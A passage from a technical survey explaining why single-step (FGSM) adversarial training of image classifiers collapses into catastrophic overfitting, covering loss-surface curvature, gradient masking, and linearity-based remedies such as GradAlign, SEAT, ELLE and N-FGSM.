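Starting the attack from a random point does not remove the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits against a one-step attack with a random start. The network reached more than 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

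### No gradient rewards a weaker attack directly

The strongest objection to the idea that training gives the network an incentive to weaken the attack is that the gradient usually doesn't account for how changing the weights would change the attack. In the training procedure of Kurakin and colleagues, the current network generates the adversarial images, and one training step then updates the weights using those images. Implementations usually treat the images as fixed data during that step.

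Write δ(θ) for the FGSM perturbation. The full derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\ell(x+\delta(\theta),y;\theta)=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{\delta\ \text{fixed}}+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)$$

The second part measures how the loss changes because the perturbation δ changes. An implementation that treats δ as a constant omits this part. Including it would make no difference for FGSM, where δ equals ε times the sign of the input gradient. The sign function has zero derivative except where its input is zero, so a small change in the weights almost always leaves δ unchanged.

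The signs do flip eventually, and the loss then jumps. Suppose the i-th component of the input gradient passes through zero, so that FGSM moves pixel i down instead of up. In the quadratic approximation, the loss at the FGSM point changes by

$$-2\varepsilon^2\sum_{j\ne i}H_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where p is the vector of gradient signs and H the Hessian. If the loss is linear, H is zero and the flip has no effect. If the loss is strongly curved, the flip can raise or lower the loss noticeably. But gradient descent follows slopes, and a jump has no slope that would steer the weights towards it.

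The objection does not depend entirely on the sign function. The version of FGSM for perturbations of limited Euclidean length rescales the gradient to that length instead of taking its sign, so the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights. The second part of the derivative would then generally be nonzero unless training treats the perturbation as a constant. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, observed the collapse with this attack too.

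So the optimizer does not search for weights that make its own attack fail, and any explanation that relies on such a search is wrong for standard implementations. The identity F = W − Γ still holds, but the optimizer can lower the training loss through a larger Γ only indirectly.

### The indirect routes

Training can weaken the attack indirectly, just by lowering the loss on a fixed set of images. In the quadratic approximation, the loss at the FGSM point is the loss at the original image plus a gradient term and a curvature term. With the signs p held fixed, an update can reduce this sum by lowering the loss at the original image, shrinking the input gradient along p, or making the curvature along p more negative. The update can change the curvature without differentiating through the attack. More negative curvature lowers the loss at the far end of the FGSM step and can leave a peak partway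 along it, where training never evaluates the loss. Once the curvature is negative enough, FGSM steps past that peak and the attack becomes weak.

The curvature term grows with ε² and the gradient term only with ε, so bending the loss becomes relatively more effective at larger radii. This is consistent with FGSM training working up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and doing worse beyond it, but the support is weak because any explanation based on nonlinearity predicts worse results at larger radii.

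The quadratic approximation also doesn't explain why the bending should carry over to new directions and other images. When training returns to an image an epoch later, it computes a new set of gradient signs, and a bend along the old direction may be irrelevant to the new one. The attack stays weak only if the bending carries over. In collapsed networks it evidently does, since FGSM fails on test images as well.

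Curvature may also rise for reasons unrelated to the attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that it increased early in training under both FGSM and PGD. It then stabilized under PGD, but under FGSM it kept growing and rose sharply at the collapse. They proposed that networks become more nonlinear to combine features of the data that together give robustness, and that FGSM is too crude to restrain the increase. On this account, the attack breaks as a side effect of learning to be robust, and training settles into the lower loss only afterwards. This would also explain why the collapse follows a period of real gains in robustness.

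Either route could leave training stuck with a weak attack. While the attack is strong, an update that damages robustness raises the training loss, and later updates can repair the damage. If the update also damages the attack, the training loss stays low and provides no signal for repair. Training can get stuck this way even if no gradient favours a weak attack. "Incentive" is therefore accurate for the objective as a whole, which is lower in the degenerate solution, but misleading for the individual update. Telling the routes apart requires measurements over single batches around the collapse, because an epoch is long enough to contain the whole sequence.

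### FGSM and PGD losses early and late in training

In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and plotted its average loss under FGSM and PGD attacks against the perturbation size. After 4,000 training iterations, the two losses were close at a perturbation size of 8/255. After 60,000, the PGD loss was far higher. In a control network trained with PGD, the two losses were close at both times.

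The control rules out the possibility that long training on CIFAR-10 always separates the two losses. Early in training, FGSM performed nearly as well as PGD on the same network on which it later failed. Γ therefore starts small and grows, as it must if it is to explain the collapse.

Vivek and Babu also tracked the distance between the network's logits (its class scores before conversion to probabilities) for an FGSM image and for a multi-step version of the same image. During FGSM training, this distance was small at first and began to increase after about 8,000 iterations, but it stayed relatively small throughout PGD training. At the end of training, enlarging the FGSM perturbation no longer raised the loss steadily in the FGSM-trained network, though it still did in the PGD-trained one. Overshooting would make the loss stop rising as the step grows.

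Vivek and Babu attribute the gap between the losses to gradient masking. But masking means that the attack misses perturbations that exist, so the gap is the masking itself, not evidence of what caused it. Their plots of the loss surface show sharp curvature late in FGSM training and none early on, so curvature and masking appear together. The plots cannot show which came first because they are only two snapshots, taken 56,000 iterations apart.

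### Degrees of masking

In an ordinary collapse, the gradient masking is weak enough that PGD-10 usually exposes it. Li and Yu's collapsed network had 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, AutoAttack and a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a more severe case of gradient masking on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They added a faint class-dependent pattern to each image and trained with FGSM at ε = 4/255. After the collapse, even 50-step PGD failed to find adversarial perturbations, but AutoAttack found them, so the network was no more robust than other collapsed networks. On the other datasets they modified this way, PGD and AutoAttack gave matching results.

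Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the curvature that made FGSM fail had become strong enough to obstruct PGD as well. That is plausible, since PGD also needs each gradient to stay accurate over the length of its step, which was 2/255 in their standard evaluation. But saturated outputs or too large a step size could produce the same pattern. AutoAttack may have succeeded because of better step sizes or its gradient-free component. The paper reports only AutoAttack's combined result, so it is unclear whether the gradients had become useless or PGD made poor use of them. Separate results for the four component attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

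The ImageNet-100 case also shows that high PGD accuracy during training doesn't prove a network is robust, because the gradient masking may have become strong enough to defeat PGD too. If PGD accuracy drops to zero, though, the network has certainly lost its robustness.

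## What the loss surface looks like before and after the collapse

A fall in PGD accuracy shows that FGSM has stopped finding harmful perturbations, but it doesn't show how the loss surface around the images has changed. Several groups have therefore studied collapsed networks by measuring the gradients within the perturbation radius around each image, or by tracking the predictions along the FGSM step.

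### Gradients in the ResNet-18 run

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment in the ResNet-18 run whose PGD accuracy fell to zero around epoch 23. Alignment was 0.85 with the random initial weights and 0.95 just before the collapse. It then dropped to 0.05 within one epoch. By this measure, the loss surface was closer to linear just before the collapse than at the start of training.

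The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped in the same way. In a recent replication, Pan saw it fall from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches. Neither cosine is conclusive alone, but in the ResNet-18 run both fell in the same epoch that the PGD loss, which had stayed within 5% of the FGSM loss, diverged from it.

A slow decline in alignment is harmless. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with FGSM at ε = 2/255 and 4/255, alignment decreased gradually over the epochs, much as it does in PGD training on CIFAR-10, and the network stayed robust. At 6/255, plain FGSM still reached 20.6% accuracy under PGD, but FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) collapsed after about three epochs, and its alignment dropped sharply. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a random start helps. They didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this difference may be due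 to chance.

### One filter in a four-filter network

It is hard to tell which weights make the loss nonlinear in a deep network, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a much smaller network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at ε = 10/255. It had a single convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. The network collapsed around epoch 6 in the same pattern as the ResNet. The PGD loss grew tenfold while the FGSM loss fell, and alignment dropped with the PGD accuracy. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require depth or a huge number of weights.

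One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. Its direction stayed the same until the end of training, but its weights and the output weights attached to it grew far larger than those of the other filters. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about what it had been before the collapse.

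A Laplace filter is so sensitive to noise because its weights sum to zero. The textbook version multiplies the central pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it, so it outputs 0 on a flat grey patch of brightness 0.5. A filter of nine equal weights with the same Euclidean length, √20, outputs 6.7 on that patch. Uniform noise with ε = 10/255 typically changes the output of either filter by about 0.10, because the effect of independent noise depends only on the filter's length. The noise therefore cannot switch the equal-weights filter's ReLU, but it alone determines whether the Laplace filter's ReLU is on if the bias is also close to zero.

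In the trained network, the Laplace filter's output plus its bias was mostly negative on clean images, so most of its ReLUs were off. Random noise switched on nearly half of them.

When 4 patches are active at the image, 50 at the noisy copy and 2 at both, the single-filter formula from the section on local linearity, with equal output weights, gives a cosine of 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14, between the two input gradients. If all 4 original patches had stayed active, the cosine would still be only 4/√200, or about 0.28. Most of the misalignment therefore comes from the newly active patches, which add large components to the gradient that were absent at the original image.

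The result of setting the filter to zero is good evidence that the filter produced most of the nonlinearity. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because high alignment does not guarantee robustness. It also does not explain why FGSM training made this filter grow. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

### Why FGSM works at the start of training

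Random initial weights make this kind of misalignment unlikely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a lower bound for a single-layer ReLU network whose weights are independent and normally distributed, with zero biases and image patches z of uniformly random pixels. As the numbers of filters and patches grow, the gradient alignment approaches a limit of at least

$$\max\Big\{\,1-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\Big[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|_2,\,z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\Big]^{1/2},\;\; 0.5\Big\},$$

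where w is a random filter.

The value 0.5 comes from the probability that a ReLU that is on at the original image is still on after the noise. The output weights are independent and average zero, so the products between different filters cancel when there are many filters, leaving roughly this probability. It is at least one half for any ε, because noise is as likely to raise the filter's output as to lower it. The other term in the bound is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the patch. In simulations with only four filters and 100 patches, alignment stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 for every ε up to 0.1, or about 25/255.

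A random filter is active at about half the patches with or without noise, so the imbalance between 4 and 50 active patches cannot arise on average at random weights and has to come from training. The lemma therefore helps explain why FGSM is a good attack at first, but it cannot predict when FGSM will stop being one, because it no longer applies once training has changed the weights.

### Errors partway along the FGSM step

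Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined points along the FGSM step, whereas gradient alignment is measured at random points. They trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs. After the collapse, the network often classified both the original image and the full FGSM perturbation correctly but misclassified some point between them. They called this decision boundary distortion.

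Kim and colleagues measured distortion by taking the images that the network classifies correctly at both ends of the attack step and testing 100 points in between. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassifies at one or more of those points. It first appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply. From epoch 45 to epoch 72, the distortion disappeared and the network regained its robustness. Then the distortion returned, and the network lost its robustness again and did not recover. The networks they trained with multi-step attacks never showed any distortion.

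A network with high distortion cannot be robust, because an image with an error partway along the step has, by definition, an adversarial example that the full step misses. This makes it less surprising that distortion and robustness moved together for so long. The more informative result is that many of the missed examples lie on the FGSM line itself, so the direction of the attack was still useful and only its length was wrong.

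Other measurements from the same work are consistent with a loss that peaks inside the radius. During the final collapse, the average pixel change in the PGD perturbations shrank, while the squared length of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. In a preprint with the same title, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) also subtracted the linear prediction εG from the measured increase in loss under FGSM. The difference, averaged over all 50,000 training images, became negative at the collapse, as expected if the loss curves downwards along the step.

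*SORA* describes a network that collapsed while training at ε = 8/255. Its FGSM accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. For steps against the gradient, which should make an image easier to classify, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. Accuracy varied smoothly for small steps, so the loss near the image is regularly curved and not simply jagged. The paper calls this pattern "epsilon overfitting" because the network has fitted particular step sizes.

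The loss surface may start to bend before classification errors appear. In *SORA*'s plots around one image, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the image and its FGSM perturbation a few updates before the collapse, while the network still classifies the whole region between them correctly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that a few "abnormal" images, whose loss decreases when they are attacked, appear before the collapse. A measure that counts only classification errors would miss this early stage.

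A network can also have no distortion and still not be robust. In their preprint, Kim and colleagues trained a network with the GradAlign regularizer on Tiny ImageNet. It lost its robustness at epoch 67, and at epoch 89 its distortion was 0% although its PGD accuracy was still close to zero. This may be partly because the measure leaves out every image that the full FGSM step fools. At the end of training, FGSM was again a strong attack on the GradAlign networks, which classified only 3.8% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 49.0% for networks trained with FGSM-RS.

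### Training on shorter steps

If the missed examples lie on the FGSM line, we could find them during training by checking points along it. Kim and colleagues compute the FGSM direction once and run the network at c equally spaced points along it. If the network misclassifies the starting point or any of these points, they train on the misclassified point nearest the start. If it classifies all of them correctly, they train on the full step. The extra points need only forward passes, which take less computation than the gradients that PGD needs.

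This prevented the collapse for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and also worked on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 test results were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| FGSM-RS with three points checked | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

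The method uses shorter perturbations on average, especially early in training, when the network misclassifies many images without any attack. To test whether shorter perturbations alone would prevent the collapse, Kim and colleagues recorded the average perturbation size in each epoch and used it as the radius for every image in an ordinary FGSM-RS run. That run still collapsed. The benefit therefore came from choosing a length for each image, which is fairly strong evidence that errors inside the radius help cause the collapse.

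However, the method doesn't solve the inner maximization, even along the one line it searches. Suppose the loss is linear and the network starts to misclassify an image 60% of the way along the step. The loss is higher at the full step, but the method trains on a point near the 60% mark. Training on these weaker examples may explain why its networks were less robust than those trained with PGD-2, although their clean accuracy was higher.

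### A collapse without an error inside the step

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) found a similar distortion after FGSM training. Their ResNet-18 collapsed around epoch 13 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Before the collapse, longer FGSM steps fooled the network more often than shorter ones. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again with longer steps. They also found a collapse without this distortion.

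They then resumed training from epoch 12 and evaluated the network batch by batch. The network was robust up to about batch 140. Between batches 140 and 392, its PGD accuracy fell to zero, while its accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step rose to almost the same level, so the FGSM direction was ineffective at all three lengths. The short step became the most damaging and the gradient norm increased quickly only after batch 392.

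In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, the step's direction failed first, and errors at short distances became common only after robustness was gone. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' claim that the problem is the step's length, not its direction. However, three test lengths could miss a narrow interval of errors between them, and Kim and colleagues saw distortion grow within the epoch in which their network collapsed. Each batch-level record covers only one run, and the difference may also come from the random start that Kim and colleagues used.

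Another experiment confirms that a perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, training collapsed with a step of 6/255 but not with 5/255. That result alone suggests that long perturbations cause the collapse. They then stretched small-step FGSM-RS perturbations to the Euclidean length of a full FGSM perturbation. These perturbations point more towards the random start and less along the gradient signs. Training did not collapse with steps of up to 0.75ε before stretching, and at 0.75ε it ended with 36.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for plain FGSM. This fits the second-order analysis, in which the curvature term depends on the perturbation's signs as well as its size.

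The collapse with a different geometry came from training with DeepFool. This attack uses a linear approximation of the class scores to estimate the distance to the nearest decision boundary, then moves the image just past it. For two classes, let m be the margin, the correct class's score minus the other's. If every pixel may change by the same amount, the estimated distance is

$$r=\frac{m}{\|\nabla_x m\|_1}.$$

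The usual attack repeats this estimate until the prediction changes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with a single estimate and lengthened the resulting step by 2%. Each image therefore had its own step length, unlike in FGSM training.

Training with one-step DeepFool also collapsed, but more slowly. PGD accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The perturbations became shorter until they no longer changed the network's prediction. Throughout training, longer steps did more damage than shorter ones, and no new decision boundary appeared along the step. The input gradients grew, but the increase was almost ten times smaller than in the FGSM-trained network.

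A hypothetical example shows how DeepFool can fail in this way. Suppose the margin along the attack direction starts at 2 and falls by 1 over the first 1/255 of pixel change, then by only 0.25 for each further 1/255. DeepFool extrapolates from the initial slope and places the boundary at 2/255. With the 2% extension it stops at 2.04/255, where the margin is still 0.74 and the prediction is still correct. The true boundary is at 5/255, well within a radius of 8/255. PGD would find it, and a full FGSM step in the same direction would cross it.

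Errors partway along the step therefore cannot be a general explanation of catastrophic overfitting. FGSM-trained networks fail this way, perhaps only at a late stage, and searching for such errors would not find the examples that one-step DeepFool misses. Nonlinearity remains a more general explanation. If the class scores were linear within the radius, DeepFool's step would cross the decision boundary whenever the boundary lay within that radius, so a network with 0% accuracy under PGD could not resist DeepFool. In both kinds of collapse, the attack's step causes less damage than the linear approximation at the image predicts.

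Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli do not explain why the geometries differ. One possible reason is that each attack leaves a different part of the radius untrained. FGSM always trains at the far end of its step, so errors can persist closer to the image. One-step DeepFool trains only as far out as its estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, and if steeper gradients shorten that estimate, errors can persist beyond it.

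## Does keeping the loss surface linear prevent the collapse?

A remedy for catastrophic overfitting is also an experiment on the explanation. If FGSM fails because the loss surface becomes nonlinear, a training method that keeps the surface nearly linear should prevent the collapse. Discussions of such remedies often run three claims together:

- **Sufficiency:** a network whose loss stays close to linear within the perturbation radius does not collapse.
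- **Necessity:** a network avoids the collapse only if its loss stays close to linear.
- **Cause:** the loss of linearity starts the collapse, and does not merely accompany it or follow from something else.

A linear loss surface is sufficient to prevent the collapse partly by definition. The collapse consists of PGD succeeding where FGSM fails, which cannot happen on an exactly linear loss because FGSM already finds the worst perturbation. Experiments can test whether a penalty that measures nonlinearity at a few points per image keeps the loss linear enough everywhere in the radius throughout training.

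### The GradAlign penalty

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment into a penalty, GradAlign, which they added to the FGSM training loss with a weight λ. The penalty is one minus the alignment, so it is zero when the gradients are parallel and one when they are orthogonal. Minimizing it requires differentiating the input gradients with respect to the weights (double backpropagation), which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. By the gradient count given earlier, PGD-10 training needs 5.5 times as much computation as FGSM, so GradAlign is still faster than PGD-10.

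With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any radius up to 16/255, with five random seeds at each radius. Further runs at 24/255 and 32/255 (about an eighth of a pixel's range) did not collapse either, nor did a run of 200 epochs. The penalty also stopped two-step PGD training from collapsing at 16/255. The resulting networks were as accurate on clean images as PGD-10 networks, whereas early stopping often lowers clean accuracy. These results are good evidence that keeping the loss surface linear is enough to prevent collapse, at least when the penalty is strong enough to keep it linear.

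The right penalty strength, λ, varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.2 at a radius of 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 2.5 and 4.0. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the test sets to find the best values at these two radii and interpolated between them. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) applied GradAlign to a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, and had to increase λ to prevent a collapse on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. On SVHN they found no competitive setting for radii of 6/255 and above, and some or all of the runs for each setting ended close to a constant classifier, which gives every image the same answer. Such a classifier has a perfectly flat loss surface, so a network can satisfy the penalty without learning anything.

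### Cheaper penalties

Li and Yu penalize the linearization error itself. Their method, SEAT, adds this error to the training loss with a weight of 0.5. It also adds the weighted error to the quantity that the attack maximizes, so the attack looks for points where the linear approximation is poor as well as for points where the loss is high. Li and Yu compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
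|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| FGSM-RS | 78.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 1.3 |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 |
| TRADES (ten-step attack) | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 |

SEAT did not collapse, but its lead over GradAlign was 2.8 points under PGD and only 0.2 points under AutoAttack, so its gradients may be slightly masked. According to Li and Yu, SEAT takes 3% as long as ten-step training. Much of this reduction comes from running 30 epochs instead of 100, since each SEAT epoch takes about 11% as long as a TRADES epoch.

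SEAT changes more than the linearity of the loss surface, so its results don't isolate the effect of linearity. Its attack maximizes the margin between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. The version with flooding also stops the training loss from falling below a level b, by replacing the loss L with |L − b| + b. Since the FGSM loss drops sharply in a collapse, flooding could oppose the collapse directly, whatever the shape of the loss surface. SEAT without flooding also avoided the collapse, so flooding cannot be the whole reason. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) present the method again in a journal version, *Revisiting single-step adversarial training for robustness and generalization*.

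Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid input gradients in the penalty altogether. Their method, ELLE, uses the fact that a linear function's value at a point between two others is the weighted average of its values at those two. For each image, it draws two random points x_a and x_b within the radius and a random weight α between 0 and 1, then penalizes the squared error

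$$E=\big|\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2,\qquad x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b.$$

This requires only loss values, so training can lower E with ordinary backpropagation. For a smooth loss, the error before squaring is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\big|v^{\top}Hv\big|,\qquad v=x_a-x_b,$$

where H is the Hessian. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature along the random direction v.

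An adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with no penalty. It switches to the full penalty whenever the error exceeds its past average by more than two standard deviations, then lets the weight decay. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
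| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| PGD-10 | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

Both versions took less than half the time of earlier linearity penalties. At 16/255, GradAlign's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs, probably because the penalty held back learning in some of them. All three penalties prevented the collapse at this radius but still trailed PGD-10, a stronger attack, by more than six points.

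ELLE can miss nonlinearity confined to the attack direction because it compares random points. In an invented example, the loss is 0.5 + 2t − 2t², where t measures progress along the FGSM direction, and the full step leaves the loss unchanged. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points within the radius typically differ in t by only about 0.015. At α = ½, ELLE's error before squaring is then about 0.0001, while the linearization error at the FGSM point is 2. Even with λ = 5,000, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues used in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the squared error would add less than 0.0001 to the loss. ELLE, like GradAlign, which also compares random points, can therefore work only if the nonlinearity that training produces extends well beyond the attack direction. The experiments suggest that it usually extends that far.

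### Where a penalty looks for nonlinearity

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that aligning the gradients at the original image and the FGSM point does not prevent the collapse, even though this penalty targets the attack direction instead of comparing random points. The paper attributes the collapse to "self-fitting", in which the network learns to recognize information that its own gradients have put into the perturbation. On this view, the FGSM point carries that information into the penalty as well.

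The failure also has a simple geometric explanation. Consider a loss that changes along the FGSM step as

$$L(t)=0.5+2t-6t^2+4t^3.$$

The loss has a slope of 2 at both the original image and the full step, so a penalty that compares the gradients at these two points is zero. In between, the loss rises to 0.69, falls to 0.31 and returns to 0.5. The full FGSM step therefore doesn't increase the loss, but PGD can find the peak about a fifth of the way along. A penalty that uses a random comparison point is harder to drive to zero in this way because the point changes at every update.

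This can't be the full explanation, because an older penalty, CURE, also compares the gradients at these two points, and training with it did not collapse in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests. It reached 43.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 18.25% at 16/255. CURE penalizes the length of the difference between the two gradients, so it restricts changes in their size as well as their direction. That may matter, since the gradient norm grows greatly in a collapse. Differences in training set-up could also explain the disagreement.

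### Why a random start helps

FGSM-RS has no linearity penalty, yet it often prevents the collapse at moderate radii. In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 8/255, plain FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Starting each attack from a random point, as FGSM-RS does, raised accuracy to 44.01%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, which was computed for different images, raised it to 42.37%.

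Wong and colleagues credited the diversity of the perturbations. Plain FGSM moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, so its perturbations always lie at a corner of the allowed box (ignoring the rare zero gradient). They argued that the network becomes robust only at these corners and that training examples should "span the entire threat model". In support, they found that PGD perturbations of a collapsed network contained more intermediate pixel changes than those of a robust one. The collapse also returned when they increased the FGSM-RS step from 10/255, which gave 46.06%, to 16/255 (2ε), which gave 0.00%. A step of 2ε moves a pixel to the edge of its range wherever it started, so all the perturbations are at corners again.

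Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training on corners alone causes the collapse. They trained networks with PGD-10, a stronger attack, at ε = 8/255, but set each pixel's perturbation to either −ε or ε before using it. The networks did not collapse. Their accuracy under PGD averaged 50.64% over five seeds, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training can therefore succeed without examples from the interior of the box if the attack chooses good corners. Diverse perturbations may still help a weak attack, but robust training doesn't require them.

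They proposed instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Take a pixel whose gradient is positive. It starts at a uniformly random change between −ε and ε, moves up by α, and stops at ε if it would go further. Averaging the squared change over the random start gives their lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\text{FGSM-RS}}\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 2\varepsilon$$

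For Wong and colleagues' preferred step of α = 1.25ε, the expression under the second root is

$$\Big(-\frac{1.953}{6}+\frac{1.5625}{2}+\frac13\Big)\varepsilon^2\approx 0.789\,\varepsilon^2,$$

and its root is about 0.888ε. With ε = 8/255, this is 7.1/255. The perturbation is thus about as long as one that moves every pixel by 7/255, even though the nominal step is 10/255. At α = 2ε the formula gives the full length ε√d, so the collapse at a step of 16/255 fits the length explanation as well as it fits the diversity explanation.

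For a fixed direction, the second-order term would then be about 21% smaller than for plain FGSM, which makes the linear approximation better.

If perturbation length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do as well as FGSM-RS. The network trained this way reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. But all three networks were trained with early stopping, so these figures measure robustness before any collapse and can't establish whether the shorter step prevents one. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, plain FGSM collapsed even with a step of 6/255.

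### Longer perturbations that do not collapse

De Jorge and colleagues then found a method that avoids the collapse with longer perturbations. Their N-FGSM adds noise η, drawn uniformly between −k and k for each pixel, and takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

$$x_{\text{N-FGSM}}=x+\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)$$

By default, k = 2ε and α = ε. Unlike FGSM-RS, the method does not clip the result back into the allowed range around the original image. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, so they centre the attack on the noisy image.

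If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, N-FGSM's average squared change per pixel is k²/3 + α², or 7ε²/3 with the default settings. At ε = 8/255, its perturbation is therefore about as long as one that moves every pixel by 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for FGSM and 7.1/255 for FGSM-RS. Under the length explanation, N-FGSM should collapse first. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it avoided the collapse at radii where FGSM and FGSM-RS failed. It also matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the computation.

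Their control experiments show that the noise makes the difference:

- Without noise, larger FGSM steps still led to 0% robust accuracy.
- With noise of size ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD, but a step of 1.5ε led to a collapse.
- With stronger noise, training tolerated longer steps.
- Clipping reduced robustness, and more so with stronger noise, because it removes part of the FGSM step and leaves a perturbation that is closer to pure noise.

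Perturbation length alone therefore cannot explain when training collapses. The proposal may still be right about FGSM-RS, whose perturbations are shorter. A broader version of the linear-approximation account also remains possible. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear between the point where it computes the gradient and the point where its step ends. In N-FGSM this distance is ε per pixel, as in plain FGSM, so the noise must help by changing the network that training produces, not by making the attack easier on a given network.

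De Jorge and colleagues plotted the final loss surfaces and found distortion after FGSM and FGSM-RS training, but none after N-FGSM or GradAlign training. N-FGSM thus seems to preserve linearity without measuring it. The researchers also compared each image's perturbations across epochs. These became much less consistent after FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed, but stayed consistent throughout N-FGSM training.

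Why noise has this effect is less clear. De Jorge and colleagues point to earlier theory in which training on noisy inputs acts as a smoothness penalty. To second order, averaging the loss over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\,\ell(x+\eta)\approx\ell(x)+\frac{k^2}{6}\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the second derivatives over single pixels. Doubling k makes the curvature term four times larger, which fits the finding that strong noise works better than weak noise. But lowering this average favours negative curvature as much as it discourages positive curvature, and negative curvature is what makes FGSM overshoot. Another possibility is that noise changes the gradient's signs from one visit to the next, so a bend in the loss that defeats one attack direction does not defeat the others. Neither argument is established, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues,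 writing after N-FGSM appeared, still called the collapse poorly understood.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that N-FGSM, despite its added noise, collapsed at large radii or on long training schedules, although de Jorge and colleagues saw only robust overfitting in their own long runs. In one test at 12/255 by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, adding the ELLE penalty to N-FGSM raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%, so the noise had evidently not removed all the harmful nonlinearity.

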